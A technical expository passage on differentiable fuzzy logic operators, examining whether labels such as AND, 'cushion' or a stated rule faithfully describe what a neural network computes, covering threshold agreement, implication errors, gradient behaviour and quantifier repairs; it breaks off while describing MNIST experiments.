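# Whether differentiable fuzzy logic operators give faithful readings of what a network computes

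## Fuzzy truth values, logical operators and the labels they put on a network

Differentiable fuzzy logic is a family of methods for connecting neural networks with logical formulas. It replaces the classical operators AND, OR, NOT and IF-THEN, which handle only true and false, with functions on the numbers between 0 and 1. A formula such as "parts of a chair are cushions or armrests" then becomes a numerical function of a network's outputs. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to lower a penalty, can work on that function. Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* traces one of the logics now in use to a 1930 paper by Jan Łukasiewicz and Alfred Tarski.

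Developers use logical terms to label networks built with fuzzy logic operators. For example, a developer might name one output "cushion", name a unit AND, and report that the network obeys a rule. These labels seem to describe what the network does, but they are only sometimes accurate.

### Why make logic differentiable

Neural networks trained only on examples often fail to learn properties that their developers know to be true of the task. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, call this the biggest obstacle to verifying neural networks. Their main example is robustness, which means that a small change to an image should change the network's output only a little. Most networks do not learn this from the data. Their proposed remedy is a differentiable logic, which combines a language for stating properties with a translation that turns each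 statement into a loss function, a penalty that grows as the network departs from the property. Training then lowers this penalty together with the usual penalty for wrong answers.

Scarce labels are another motive. van Krieken (2024), in *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems*, describes a network that predicts a traffic light is both red and green. We can tell this is wrong without labeling the image, and a rule against the combination can lower one of the two predictions.

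Classical logic gives gradient descent no direction for adjusting a network. Suppose a network gives 0.7 to one statement and 0.6 to another. If we round both values to true, their conjunction is true, and it stays true if the 0.7 becomes 0.71 or 0.69. If we multiply the two numbers instead, the conjunction has the value 0.42, which rises by 0.006 when the first number rises by 0.01.

### The operators

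A truth value is a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true) assigned to a statement. An atom is a statement with no logical operators, such as "object 2 is a cushion", and its truth value usually comes from a neural network. Logicians read the number as a degree of truth, so "Petr is tall" can be partly true because tallness has no exact cutoff. In neural systems the number is often closer to confidence, and *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), which presents a framework for training networks with logical formulas, describes it that way. An output of 0.5 for "cushion" may therefore mean that the object is a borderline cushion or that the network is uncertain, and the logical operators use the same arithmetic in both cases.

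The negation of a truth value a is 1 − a. AND is generalised by a t-norm: a function of two truth values that gives the same result in either order and under any grouping, never falls when an input rises, and returns a when the other input is 1. These conditions force the classical truth table at 0 and 1 but allow many different functions in between. Three t-norms dominate the field, called Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz. The choice has a mathematical reason, since every other continuous t-norm can be pieced together from versions of these three. A t-conorm generalises OR, and each t-norm T gives one through De Morgan's law, as 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b).

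IF-THEN has two standard constructions. The S-implication rewrites "if a then c" as "not a, or c". The R-implication is the largest truth value b for which (a AND b) does not exceed c. Both fall as a rises and rise with c. An aggregator combines many truth values x₁, …, xₙ into one to represent "for all" or "there exists".

| | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| a AND b (t-norm) | min(a, b) | a·b | max(a + b − 1, 0) |
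| a OR b (t-conorm) | max(a, b) | a + b − a·b | min(a + b, 1) |
| IF a THEN c (S-implication) | max(1 − a, c) | 1 − a + a·c | min(1 − a + c, 1) |
| IF a THEN c (R-implication) | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | min(1 − a + c, 1) |
| For all | smallest xᵢ | product of all xᵢ | max(sum of xᵢ − (n − 1), 0) |
| There exists | largest xᵢ | 1 − product of all (1 − xᵢ) | min(sum of xᵢ, 1) |

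With a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, the conjunction is 0.6 in the Gödel family, 0.42 in the product family and 0.3 in the Łukasiewicz family. The label AND fits all three functions equally well. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) says its own operators reproduce the Boolean connectives at 0 and 1 and are "genuinely many-valued" in between.

The table follows machine-learning practice, which departs from strict fuzzy logic in places. Logicians define the negation of a as "if a then 0", using the R-implication. For Łukasiewicz this gives 1 − a, but for Gödel and product it gives 1 when a is exactly 0 and 0 for everything else, so the negation of 0.01 is completely false. That function is useless for training, so the field uses 1 − a throughout. Developers also mix families freely. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) reports experiments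 in which the combinations that improved learning most no longer satisfied the usual logical laws. Aggregators need not come from a t-norm either. Some are averages, and a developer can use the plain mean for both "for all" and "there exists", in which case the two labels refer to the same function.

In a worked example from the same paper, a network processes a picture with two objects and must satisfy the rule that any part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. It assigns 0.9 to "object 1 is a chair", 0.95 to "object 2 is part of object 1", 0.5 to "object 2 is a cushion" and 0.1 to "object 2 is an armrest". With product operators, the IF part is 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.855 and the THEN part is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55. The S-implication then gives 1 − 0.855 + 0.855 · 0.55, or about 0.615. The other three pairings of the objects, including each object with itself, all score above 0.99, and multiplying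 the four values gives 0.612 for the whole rule. Training uses the negative of this number as the loss. Of all the atoms, "object 2 is a cushion" has the strongest influence on the loss, so a training step mostly raises that value, which is also the change a sensible person would make. Gödel operators would have scored the chair-and-cushion pairing at 0.5 and Łukasiewicz operators at 0.75.

### Three places for the operators

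In the chair example, every operator sits outside the network, in the training loss. The network takes in a picture and puts out numbers, and separate code combines those numbers into the value of the rule. After training, the developers can delete that code and the network runs as before. It contains no AND unit, IF-THEN unit or stored copy of the rule, which has only influenced the weights. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, call this soft encoding and note that the resulting networks often do not encode the knowledge exactly, especially where rule and data conflict. The method is still in use, and *Time to Reason* (2026) compares the same three families of operators for training with rules about sequences of events.

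Other designs build the operators into the network's units. The idea that a neuron is a logic gate goes back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. *Logical Neural Networks* (Riegel, Gray and colleagues, 2020) revives it by using one neuron for each connective in each formula and constraining the neuron's activation function to match that connective. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) puts connectives inside a transformer, the architecture of today's language models. Some of the model's hidden units compute two numbers A and B between 0 and 1 and output either A·B ("A and B") or A·(1 − B) ("A but not B"). With 125 million parameters, the model predicts text about as well as a standard transformer of the same size. The connectives are part of the model's computation, so removing them would change its output.

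The operators can also be introduced after training, in a formula fitted to a network that may have been trained without any logic. This is possible because the Łukasiewicz operators are piecewise linear, and so are networks of ReLU units, the common kind of neuron that outputs its weighted input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) presents an algorithm that extracts formulas from such networks. *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks* (Preto and Finger, 2026) constructs a set of formulas, called a logical twin, that reproduces the network's computation without growing exponentially in size.

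Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen (2026) prove in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* that ReLU networks with rational weights have the same expressive power as certain fuzzy logics, once the activations are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Every such network, including one with random weights, therefore has a matching formula, so the existence of a formula is not a sign that the network reasons logically. Preto and Finger acknowledge that people may be unable to read large formulas.

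### Atom labels, connective labels and rule labels

People make three kinds of claim when they describe these systems in logical terms. An atom label claims that an output detects a named concept, a connective label claims that a unit computes a named connective, and a rule label claims that the network obeys a stated formula. Each claim can be true or false regardless of the others, but they are easy to confuse because a single sentence, such as "the network knows that chair parts are cushions or armrests", seems to make all three.

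For example, a small network in a car might have an output r labelled "the light is red", an output p labelled "a pedestrian is on the crossing", a unit u labelled AND, and an output s labelled "stop". The stated rule is "if the light is red and a pedestrian is on the crossing, stop". All the labels are correct in the version the developers intended, where r detects a red light, p detects a pedestrian on the crossing, u computes r·p, and s copies u.

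Suppose r actually responds to the brake lights of the car ahead. The connective label is still right, since unit u still multiplies and s still copies u's output. The rule label is also right as a statement about the four numbers, because the IF part never exceeds the THEN part, which makes any R-implication fully true. Only the atom label is wrong, but the rule loses its practical value as a result, because the car now has a rule about brake lights.

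Or suppose the detectors are good and u computes max(r, p). The car then stops for a red light with no pedestrian and for a pedestrian at a green light. The rule still holds, because max(r, p) is never below r·p. The atom labels are correct, but the label AND is wrong because u computes an OR. If u instead computes the product but its connection to s is missing, s stays at 0. The atom and connective labels are then correct, but the rule fails completely at r = p = 1.

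Oskin's language model is a real example of a correct connective label without good atom labels. Its design guarantees that a unit computes A·B, but Oskin found that A and B are mostly mixtures of several features with no clean name, apart from a small readable subset. A reader therefore usually knows that the unit computes a conjunction but not what its inputs represent. With a fuzzy loss, there are atom labels and a rule label to check, but no unit for a connective label to describe.

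All of these labels also depend on a convention about which activations count as true. A unit that outputs min(a, b) is a Gödel AND if high numbers mean true. If high numbers mean false, so that an activation x stands for the truth value 1 − x, the same unit computes the maximum of the truth values and is an OR. More generally, d'Avila Garcez and Odense argue that if an analyst may map network states to logical meanings in any way, then every network encodes every body of knowledge, and it is empty to claim that a network encodes a particular one. They compare this to the philosopher John Searle's remark that, under a free enough mapping, the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. Their answer is to restrict the mapping. For a fuzzy-logic reading, this means at least settling the convention before checking how well the labels fit.

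### Faithful and plausible

Here, a label is faithful if a person who relies on it correctly predicts what the labelled part computes on familiar inputs, on new inputs, and when an experimenter sets some of the internal values by hand. The last condition is needed in cases like the car. If every test picture has both a red light and a pedestrian or neither, then r·p and max(r, p) agree on the whole test set whenever the detectors are certain, so AND and OR fit u equally well there. Setting r to 1 and p to 0 distinguishes them, because r·p is then 0 and max(r, p) is 1.

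The plausibility of a label is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. The distinction comes from research on explaining language-processing systems, and its best-known statement is in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Jacovi and Goldberg took the two terms from earlier work and argued that researchers kept confusing them. To show the danger, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction.

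They also use a thought experiment to argue that an explanation's helpfulness is no evidence that it is faithful. Imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers. But the highlights would still misrepresent what the model used.

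Logical labels are especially prone to this confusion because the words sound plausible whether or not they describe what the network computes. The developer picked the word "cushion" before training began, and AND is a word everyone understands. Riegel and colleagues write that every neuron in their networks "has a meaning". Jacovi and Goldberg would check that claim, like any claim of built-in interpretability, by the same standards as a post-hoc explanation. The check can be a proof where the design fixes what a unit computes, which is an advantage of constrained neurons over heat maps, but no such proof shows that the atom labels are correct.

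They advise keeping human judgement and human-provided correct answers out of tests of faithfulness, because these measure what the model ought to do. That advice can't fully apply to an atom label, because "cushion" is a human concept and somebody has to decide which pictures contain cushions. But it still implies that the network's mistakes count as much as its successes. If the output also fires on striped curtains, the faithful label is something like "striped fabric", however well "cushion" scores on the pictures at hand.

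Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be faithful without exception, and propose asking how faithful it is for a given model, task and region of the inputs. This approach suits fuzzy operators well, because the label AND can be exactly right for a unit when its inputs are close to 0 or 1 but a poor description when they are 0.7 and 0.6.

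## Whether the connectives keep their Boolean meaning between 0 and 1

The Boolean truth tables fix the outputs of fuzzy operators only when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. Trained networks almost never produce those values because, as van Krieken and colleagues point out, the networks' truth values usually come from a sigmoid or softmax, whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1. A unit labelled AND therefore almost always receives inputs such as 0.7 and 0.6.

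Most people read truth values between 0 and 1 by rounding them. Under this threshold reading, a statement is true if its value is above a cut-off, normally 1/2, and false if it is below. To test a connective, we can compare the rounded output of the fuzzy operator with the output of the Boolean connective on the rounded inputs. If the two always agree, anyone who knows which inputs count as true can predict whether the output does.

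### Min, max and 1 − a pass the test

The smaller of two numbers is above 1/2 exactly when both are, so min agrees with AND after rounding. The larger is above 1/2 exactly when at least one of them is, so max agrees with OR. And 1 − a is above 1/2 exactly when a is below 1/2, so 1 − a agrees with NOT. A longer formula repeats these three operations, so rounding its output gives the same result as rounding its inputs and applying Boolean logic.

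Daniele and van Krieken (2025), in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search*, prove this for positive and negative numbers with a cut-off at 0. Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, restate it for truth values with a cut-off at 1/2. Both exclude values exactly at the cut-off, because a statement there has the same value as its negation. If no atom equals 1/2, no formula does either, since the value of a formula built from min, max and 1 − a is always an atom's value or 1 minus that value.

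Whether the connectives keep their Boolean meaning depends on the choice of negation and on the cut-off for reading a value as true. Under Gödel negation, a statement at 0.1 has a negation at 0, so both read as false at a cut-off of 1/2. Min and max agree with AND and OR at any cut-off, but the negation 1 − a agrees with NOT only at 1/2.

### Product and Łukasiewicz fail it

On the threshold reading, two statements at 0.7 are both true, but their conjunction is false, at 0.49 with the product operator and 0.4 with the Łukasiewicz operator. Two statements at 0.4 are both false, but their disjunction is true, at 0.64 with the product operator and 0.8 with the Łukasiewicz operator.

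These errors always go in the same direction. For any t-norm, a AND b cannot exceed a AND 1, which is a, and likewise cannot exceed b, so no t-norm exceeds min. A conjunction with a false part is therefore always read as false. The only possible error for AND is to read a conjunction of true parts as false, and for OR it is to read a disjunction of false parts as true.

The mistakes are common for middling values. If we draw two inputs at random between 1/2 and 1, the product AND counts as false 39% of the time and the Łukasiewicz AND half the time. Moving the cut-off for the output does not fix this. With the product, 0.6 AND 0.6 should count as true but gives 0.36, while 1 AND 0.4 should count as false but gives 0.4, so any cut-off low enough to get the first right gets the second wrong.

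The nilpotent minimum, which van Krieken and colleagues include in their comparison, also passes at 1/2. It returns min(a, b) when a + b is more than 1 and 0 otherwise. Two values above 1/2 add up to more than 1, so it returns the smaller one, which is also above 1/2. It fails with a cut-off of 0.3, because 0.4 counts as true but 0.4 AND 0.4 gives 0. A t-norm that passes at every cut-off must give a AND a the value a, and *Boolean and ortho fuzzy subset logics* (2014) contains a proof that, under mild conditions, only min and max have this property.

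Bizzaro and Daniele examined how the errors affect systems that learn rules. In their language, a developer can leave part of a formula open by writing [a, b], and training then selects a or b. The network stores a weight for each candidate and computes (w₁ AND a) OR (w₂ AND b). After training, a reader rounds the weights and writes down the formula that remains. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, a is 0.7 and b is 0. The written formula is "a", which rounds to true. Gödel operators give 0.6, which also rounds to true, but product operators give 0.42, which rounds to false.

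On 12 tabular datasets, they compared their Gödel system with MLLP, an earlier rule learner that uses product operators. MLLP had a mean F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) of 0.87, but the rules extracted from it scored 0.84. The Gödel system scored 0.85, and rounding could not change its answers. An ordinary neural network scored 0.89, so getting an exact reading meant somewhat worse classification.

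Scores on individual datasets changed by more than the averages, in both directions. After extraction, MLLP's score fell from 0.83 to 0.74 on the chess data but rose from 0.69 to 0.75 on the bank-marketing data. The rules extracted from the bank-marketing network performed better than the network itself, but the difference in scores still means they describe it inaccurately.

Min and max are harder to train with because each passes a gradient to only one input. In *Logical Neural Networks*, Riegel and colleagues instead constrain each neuron's weights so that its output satisfies a threshold condition.

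### Most implications fail too

Two cases are enough to separate the five common versions of IF-THEN. In the first, a = 0.6 and c = 0.4, so the condition is true, the conclusion is false, and the implication should read as false. In the second, a = 0.4 and c = 0.3, so both are false and the implication should read as true.

| Implication | Formula | a = 0.6, c = 0.4 (should be false) | a = 0.4, c = 0.3 (should be true) |
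|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes (Gödel S-implication) | max(1 − a, c) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Reichenbach (product S-implication) | 1 − a + a·c | 0.64, wrong | 0.72 |
| Łukasiewicz (both constructions) | min(1 − a + c, 1) | 0.8, wrong | 0.9 |
| Gödel (R-implication) | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 0.4 | 0.3, wrong |
| Goguen (product R-implication) | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 0.67, wrong | 0.75 |

Only Kleene-Dienes is correct on both inputs, and it is also correct on all others because it consists of max and 1 − a. The name "Gödel" is ambiguous here because that family's S-implication is correct and its R-implication is not.

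The Reichenbach and Łukasiewicz implications are always at least max(1 − a, c), so the only error they can produce is to count a broken rule as satisfied. For someone checking a safety rule, that is the worse error. The Łukasiewicz implication stays above 1/2 as long as a exceeds c by less than 1/2. If a car's network gives 0.95 to "a pedestrian is on the crossing" and 0.46 to "stop", the rule "if a pedestrian is on the crossing, stop" scores 0.51, so it counts as satisfied. The Gödel R-implication produces only the opposite error, counting satisfied rules as broken, and the Goguen implication produces both.

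The same thing happens in the chair example if we lower "object 2 is a cushion" from 0.5, which was a tie, to 0.45. After rounding, object 1 is a chair, object 2 is part of it, and object 2 is neither a cushion nor an armrest, so the rule is broken. With S-implications, the whole rule scores 0.45 with Gödel operators, which rounds to false, but 0.57 with product operators and 0.70 with Łukasiewicz operators, which both round to true.

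### The error grows with the number of inputs

Ten conjuncts at 0.9 each count as true, but their conjunction is 0.9 with min, 0.35 with the product and 0 with the Łukasiewicz operator. The product falls below 1/2 at the seventh conjunct. The Łukasiewicz value is exactly 1/2 at the fifth and falls below it at the sixth.

If all n conjuncts have the same truth value, that value must exceed 2^(−1/n) for the product to read as true, and 1 − 1/(2n) for Łukasiewicz. The demands become severe for long conjunctions:

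| Number of conjuncts | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.933 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.9931 | 0.995 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.9993 | 0.9995 |

"For all" is a conjunction with one conjunct per object, so a rule about 1,000 images falls in the last row. A network could give every instance of the rule 0.99, and the product score would still be only about 0.00004. "There exists" has the reverse problem. If a detector scores each of ten regions of a picture 0.1 for "contains a pedestrian", the statement that some region contains one scores 0.1 with max, 0.65 with the product family and 1 with Łukasiewicz. Replacing the t-norm with a plain average removes the dependence on the number of instances, but it can hide exceptions. Nine instances at 0.9 and one at 0.1 average 0.82, so "for all" scores high even though one instance clearly fails.

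With smooth operators, error can grow much more slowly. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) uses penalties from −∞ (completely true) to +∞ (completely false), with smooth approximations of min and max that become closer as a setting p rises. For n equal penalties x, the smooth conjunction is x + (log n)/p, so the error grows with the logarithm of n. Reversing the sign of the penalties and applying a sigmoid converts them to truth values. With p = 10, a conjunction of ten equal truth values then exceeds 0.5 only if each is above 0.56, and a conjunction of 1,000 only if each is above 0.67.

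### Which laws each family keeps

Classical logic has laws that let us rewrite a formula without changing its meaning. Each fuzzy family keeps some of these laws and loses others. In the table, negation is 1 − a, and "yes" means the law holds for all truth values between 0 and 1.

| Law | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotence: a AND a equals a | yes | no | no |
| Excluded middle: a OR NOT a equals 1 | no | no | yes |
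| Double negation: NOT NOT a equals a | yes | yes | yes |
| De Morgan: NOT (a AND b) equals NOT a OR NOT b | yes | yes | yes |
| Distributivity: a AND (b OR c) equals (a AND b) OR (a AND c) | yes | no | no |
| Contraposition, S-implication | yes | yes | yes |
| Contraposition, R-implication | no | no | yes |

Contraposition is the law that "if a then c" equals "if not c then not a". De Morgan's law holds everywhere because the field uses it to define OR from AND. No column could be all "yes", because idempotence forces AND and OR to be min and max, and excluded middle then fails, since max(a, 1 − a) equals 1 only when a is 0 or 1. With Gödel operators, however, a OR NOT a is never below 1/2. More generally, classically equivalent formulas that contain only min, max and 1 − a always have values on the same side of 1/2, but the exact values can differ. For example, (b AND a) OR (b AND NOT a)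 is classically equivalent to b, but when a = 0.6 and b = 0.9 its Gödel value is 0.6.

In the other families, rewriting a rule can change its reading. Take "if a pedestrian is on the crossing, brake and sound the horn", with truth values of 0.75 for the pedestrian and 0.6 for each action. A developer could write this as one rule or as two rules joined by AND. With S-implications and product operators, the single rule scores 0.52 and the pair scores 0.49. With Łukasiewicz operators, the single rule scores 0.45 and the pair 0.70. With Gödel operators, both versions score 0.6.

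Replacing a rule with its contrapositive can change its value even more. If "there is a pedestrian" has the value 0.9 and "the car stops" has the value 0.6, the Goguen implication gives 0.67 to "if there is a pedestrian, the car stops" and 0.25 to "if the car does not stop, there is no pedestrian".

*Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) checks many of these laws in Coq, a program that verifies every step of a proof. With 1 − a as negation, it confirms that only Gödel of the three families is idempotent. It also proves that Gödel and product are sound, meaning that a formula with value exactly 1 is true in Boolean logic and one with value exactly 0 is false.

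Łukasiewicz logic is not sound. In the group's translation, "1 = 2" has the truth value 2/3, so the Łukasiewicz value of "1 = 2 or 1 = 2" is 1. The Yager operators generalise Łukasiewicz, and the group had earlier tried to prove on paper that they are sound, by analogy with the other logics. The group found the mistake through its work in Coq.

Soundness is much weaker than the threshold test. The product family is sound because it gives no false results at exactly 0 and 1, but that does little to help someone interpret a value of 0.49. Thresholding these atoms would also wrongly make "1 = 2" true, even before any connective is applied.

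*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise in Rocq, formerly Coq, with the negation that logicians use. Under that definition, double negation fails for Gödel and product, because NOT 0.3 is 0 and NOT 0 is 1, so negating 0.3 twice gives 1. The two formalisations therefore reach opposite results on double negation for logics with the same names, and both results are correct because the definitions of negation differ.

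The 2024 work also covers STL, a logic for signals that change over time, in which positive numbers mean true and negative numbers mean false. Its smooth AND is positive when all its inputs are positive and negative when any input is negative, so it matches Boolean AND when these values are thresholded at 0. But it is not associative, so grouping the conjuncts differently can change the value. Values of exactly 0 are also a problem, because the equation "3 = 3" and its negation both have the value 0. Affeldt and colleagues counted 0 as true and had to leave out negation to prove soundness.

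### Whether rounding is the wrong test

A defender of fuzzy logic can reply that truth degrees are meant to be graded. If "Petr is tall" and "Petr is strong" are each true to degree 0.7, then 0.49 may be a reasonable degree for "Petr is tall and strong", and rounding discards the information the degrees were meant to carry. Losing idempotence can also be deliberate. Flinkow and colleagues borrow from linear logic the idea that truth values are resources that can't be duplicated freely, so using a statement twice should have a different effect from using it once. Mathematical fuzzy logic also has two ANDs. Fagin, Riegel and Gray (2020), in *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics*, note that Łukasiewicz logic has a strong conjunction, max(a + b − 1, 0), and a weak one, min.

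This reply is fair, but it makes the label AND harder to justify, because a graded reading has to predict numbers. Fagin and colleagues worked out rules for deriving everything that follows from given truth values. Suppose A OR B has the value 0.5. In Gödel logic, one of the two must then be 0.5 and the other no higher, while in Łukasiewicz logic A and B must add up to 0.5. Fagin and colleagues prove that no finite combination of separate statements about A and about B can express the Łukasiewicz conclusion, so a graded reading sometimes has to describe how two values vary together.

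An experimenter can test such predictions by changing an input. If A = 0.2 and B = 0.3, raising A to 0.3 leaves a Gödel OR at 0.3 but raises a product OR from 0.44 to 0.51 and a Łukasiewicz OR from 0.5 to 0.6. A reader who knows only that the unit is an OR cannot predict which will happen.

The degrees also need a meaning outside the network. If they are probabilities, the product gives the right answer for independent events, and ten independent events with probability 0.9 do have only a 35% chance of all happening. Min gives the highest probability a conjunction can have given the probabilities of its two parts, and the Łukasiewicz AND gives the lowest. Choosing a family then means assuming something about how the inputs depend on each other. We can check that assumption against data, because statements that score 0.35 should turn out true about 35% of the time. If the degrees instead measure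 something like tallness, people need to agree on a scale before anyone can say that 0.49 is correct.

Even then, many systems have to turn a degree into a decision. A car either brakes or does not, so its developers must choose a cut-off, and a person supervising the car needs to know which combinations of inputs will push the degree past it.

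## Training AND, OR and the quantifiers by gradient descent

People read a fuzzy formula by its truth value, but gradient descent uses only its derivatives, the rates at which that value changes as each atom's truth value changes. At each training step, the formula's part of the loss moves the network's weights in proportion to these derivatives. If they are all zero, the formula contributes nothing to that step, and if this happens at every step, the final weights are the same as they would have been without the formula.

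This affects rule labels because developers often treat training on a rule as evidence that the network follows it. They add "stop for pedestrians" to the loss, train the network, and report that it obeys the rule. It may do so only because the ordinary examples taught it to stop. If the formula's gradient was zero throughout training, including the formula in the loss is no evidence for the label. A nonzero gradient is necessary but not sufficient, because training can also push the atoms' truth values in the wrong direction.

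### The derivatives of AND and OR

The Gödel AND, min(a, b), equals a when a is the smaller input, so it rises one for one with a and does not change with b. The product a·b rises by b for each unit increase in a. The Łukasiewicz AND, max(a + b − 1, 0), rises one for one with both inputs when they add up to more than 1, and otherwise stays at 0. The same reasoning gives the derivatives of OR. The table shows the derivatives with respect to a, and swapping a and b gives those with respect to b.

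| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 if a < b, 0 if a > b | 1 if a > b, 0 if a < b |
| Product | b | 1 − b |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 if a + b > 1, 0 if a + b < 1 | 1 if a + b < 1, 0 if a + b > 1 |

In the chair example, the network gave 0.5 to "object 2 is a cushion" and 0.1 to "object 2 is an armrest", and the rule required at least one of them to be true. What the network learns from this rule depends on the operators. With product operators, the derivative of the whole rule is 0.77 with respect to "cushion" and 0.43 with respect to "armrest", so training raises both but favours the likelier one. With Gödel operators, the derivatives are 1 and 0, so training raises only "cushion". With Łukasiewicz operators, both are 1, so training pushes both up equally.

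The product AND has its smallest derivatives where the conjunction is most clearly false, which van Krieken and colleagues call "not a sensible learning strategy". If both inputs are 0.9, each derivative is 0.9, but if both are 0.1, each is only 0.1. The product OR behaves better, because the derivative for one input grows as the other becomes less true.

In a nested formula, backpropagation multiplies the derivatives along the path from the whole formula to an atom. Gödel derivatives are always 1, 0 or −1, so the gradient may vanish but doesn't shrink gradually with depth. With product logic, five nested ANDs whose other inputs are all 0.5 reduce the gradient to about 3% of its original size.

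### Regions without a gradient

An operator has a vanishing derivative if the derivative is zero over a whole region of inputs, so training gets no signal there. A zero at an isolated point, such as a = 1/2 for the product version of "a OR NOT a", does not count because any small change in a restores the signal. An operator is single-passing if it passes a gradient to at most one of its inputs, as min and max do. Any formula built only from single-passing operators is also single-passing, so a Gödel rule about thousands of images passes a gradient to at most one atom at a time.

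The Łukasiewicz AND has zero gradient when a + b is below 1, which covers half of its inputs. These are the inputs where the conjunction is false and most needs correcting. The Łukasiewicz OR has zero gradient when a + b exceeds 1, where the disjunction already counts as fully true.

The problem is much worse for "for all", which combines many inputs. The Łukasiewicz version has a nonzero gradient only if its n inputs add up to more than n − 1. This condition holds in half of the unit square for two inputs, in 1/6 of the unit cube for three, and in 1/n! of the unit hypercube for n. If ten inputs are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of a nonzero gradient is 1 in 3,628,800.

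The nilpotent minimum returns the smallest input if the two smallest add up to more than 1, and returns 0 otherwise. Its gradient is nonzero on 1/2^(n−1) of the input space. This happens when either all n inputs exceed 1/2, or one input m is below 1/2 and all the others exceed 1 − m. Each case has probability 1/2^n, so for ten inputs the total is 1 in 512.

The Yager operators have a setting p that moves them from Łukasiewicz (p = 1) towards min (large p). Their AND is max(1 − ((1 − a)^p + (1 − b)^p)^(1/p), 0). A higher p enlarges the region with a gradient, but that region still shrinks quickly as inputs are added:

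| Number of inputs | Łukasiewicz | Nilpotent minimum | Yager, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 6.3% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.00003% | 0.2% | 0.25% |

These percentages assume random inputs, but a trained network's outputs are not random. If a network already satisfies almost every instance of a rule, the Łukasiewicz gradient can be nonzero. However, a rule about every ordered pair in a batch of 64 images has 4,096 instances, and their average truth value must exceed 0.9997 for the gradient to be nonzero. The formula can therefore only help refine a network that already nearly obeys the rule.

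For "there exists", the Łukasiewicz aggregator has a gradient only while the inputs add up to less than 1. Training can do without the gradient once some input scores high, but the sum can reach 1 before any input does. In the earlier example, ten image regions each score 0.1 for "contains a pedestrian", so the formula already counts as completely true and stops influencing training, although the network has not found a pedestrian in any region.

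### Repairing the quantifiers

The product version of "for all" has a gradient almost everywhere, but it can be tiny. The derivative for one input is the product of all the others, so with ten inputs at 0.5 it is about 0.002. With hundreds of inputs, the product can become too small for a computer to represent. The usual fix is the log-product aggregator, which sums the logarithms of the inputs. Because the logarithm is increasing, the same network outputs maximise both versions. The derivative for an input x is now 1/x, regardless of the other inputs. It is 2 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.1, so the instances that violate the rule most get the strongest correction. The negative of this sum is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier, with "true" as the correct answer for every instance.

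The result, however, runs from minus infinity to 0, so it is no longer a truth value. A developer can't feed it into another connective and can use it only for the outermost "for all". Converting it back to a truth value gives the plain product, which has the problems of interpretation described earlier.

Another repair removes the Yager aggregator's cut-off at 0, which makes its gradient zero where it applies, and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. This gives 1 − ((1/n) · Σ(1 − xᵢ)^p)^(1/p), which van Krieken and colleagues call the generalized mean error. With p = 1 it is the plain average, and with larger p it gives more weight to low inputs. For example, nine instances at 0.9 and one at 0.1 average 0.82. With p = 2 the value is 0.70, and the derivative is 0.3 for the low input and 0.033 for each of the others.

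Giving exceptions more weight can make training worse. Suppose the rule is "all ravens are black" and one raven is covered in red paint. If the network correctly recognises it as a red raven, min puts the entire gradient on that bird, and training pushes the network away from a correct answer. The generalized mean error spreads the gradient over all the birds, and the developer can set how strongly the exception counts with p.

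For "there exists", the corresponding repair is the generalized mean, ((1/n) · Σxᵢ^p)^(1/p), with p above 1 so that the most likely witnesses get the largest gradients. It trains well but changes the meaning of the quantifier. If one of ten regions certainly contains a pedestrian and the other nine certainly do not, "some region contains a pedestrian" is true, but with p = 1.5 its value is 0.22. The value reaches 1 only if all ten regions certainly contain a pedestrian.

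### Results on handwritten digits

Van Krieken and colleagues reported the founding experiments on these questions in 2020 and revised the work in 2021. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, and kept only 1% of the labels. A small network trained on these labels alone reached 95.18% accuracy. The unlabeled images could help only through logical rules, so any improvement on that accuracy had to come from the rules.

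The "same" problem adds a second output that judges whether two images show the same digit. Its rules include "if x is a zero and y is a zero, they are the same" and "if x is a zero and x and y are the same, y is a zero", and the other digits have matching rules. The "sum9" problem adds an output that judges whether two digits sum to 9. One of its rules says that for every image there is another whose digit brings the sum to 9, and another rule lists the ten pairs of digits that do so, from zero and nine to nine and zero. In both problems, the network also learned the extra output from the labelled images.

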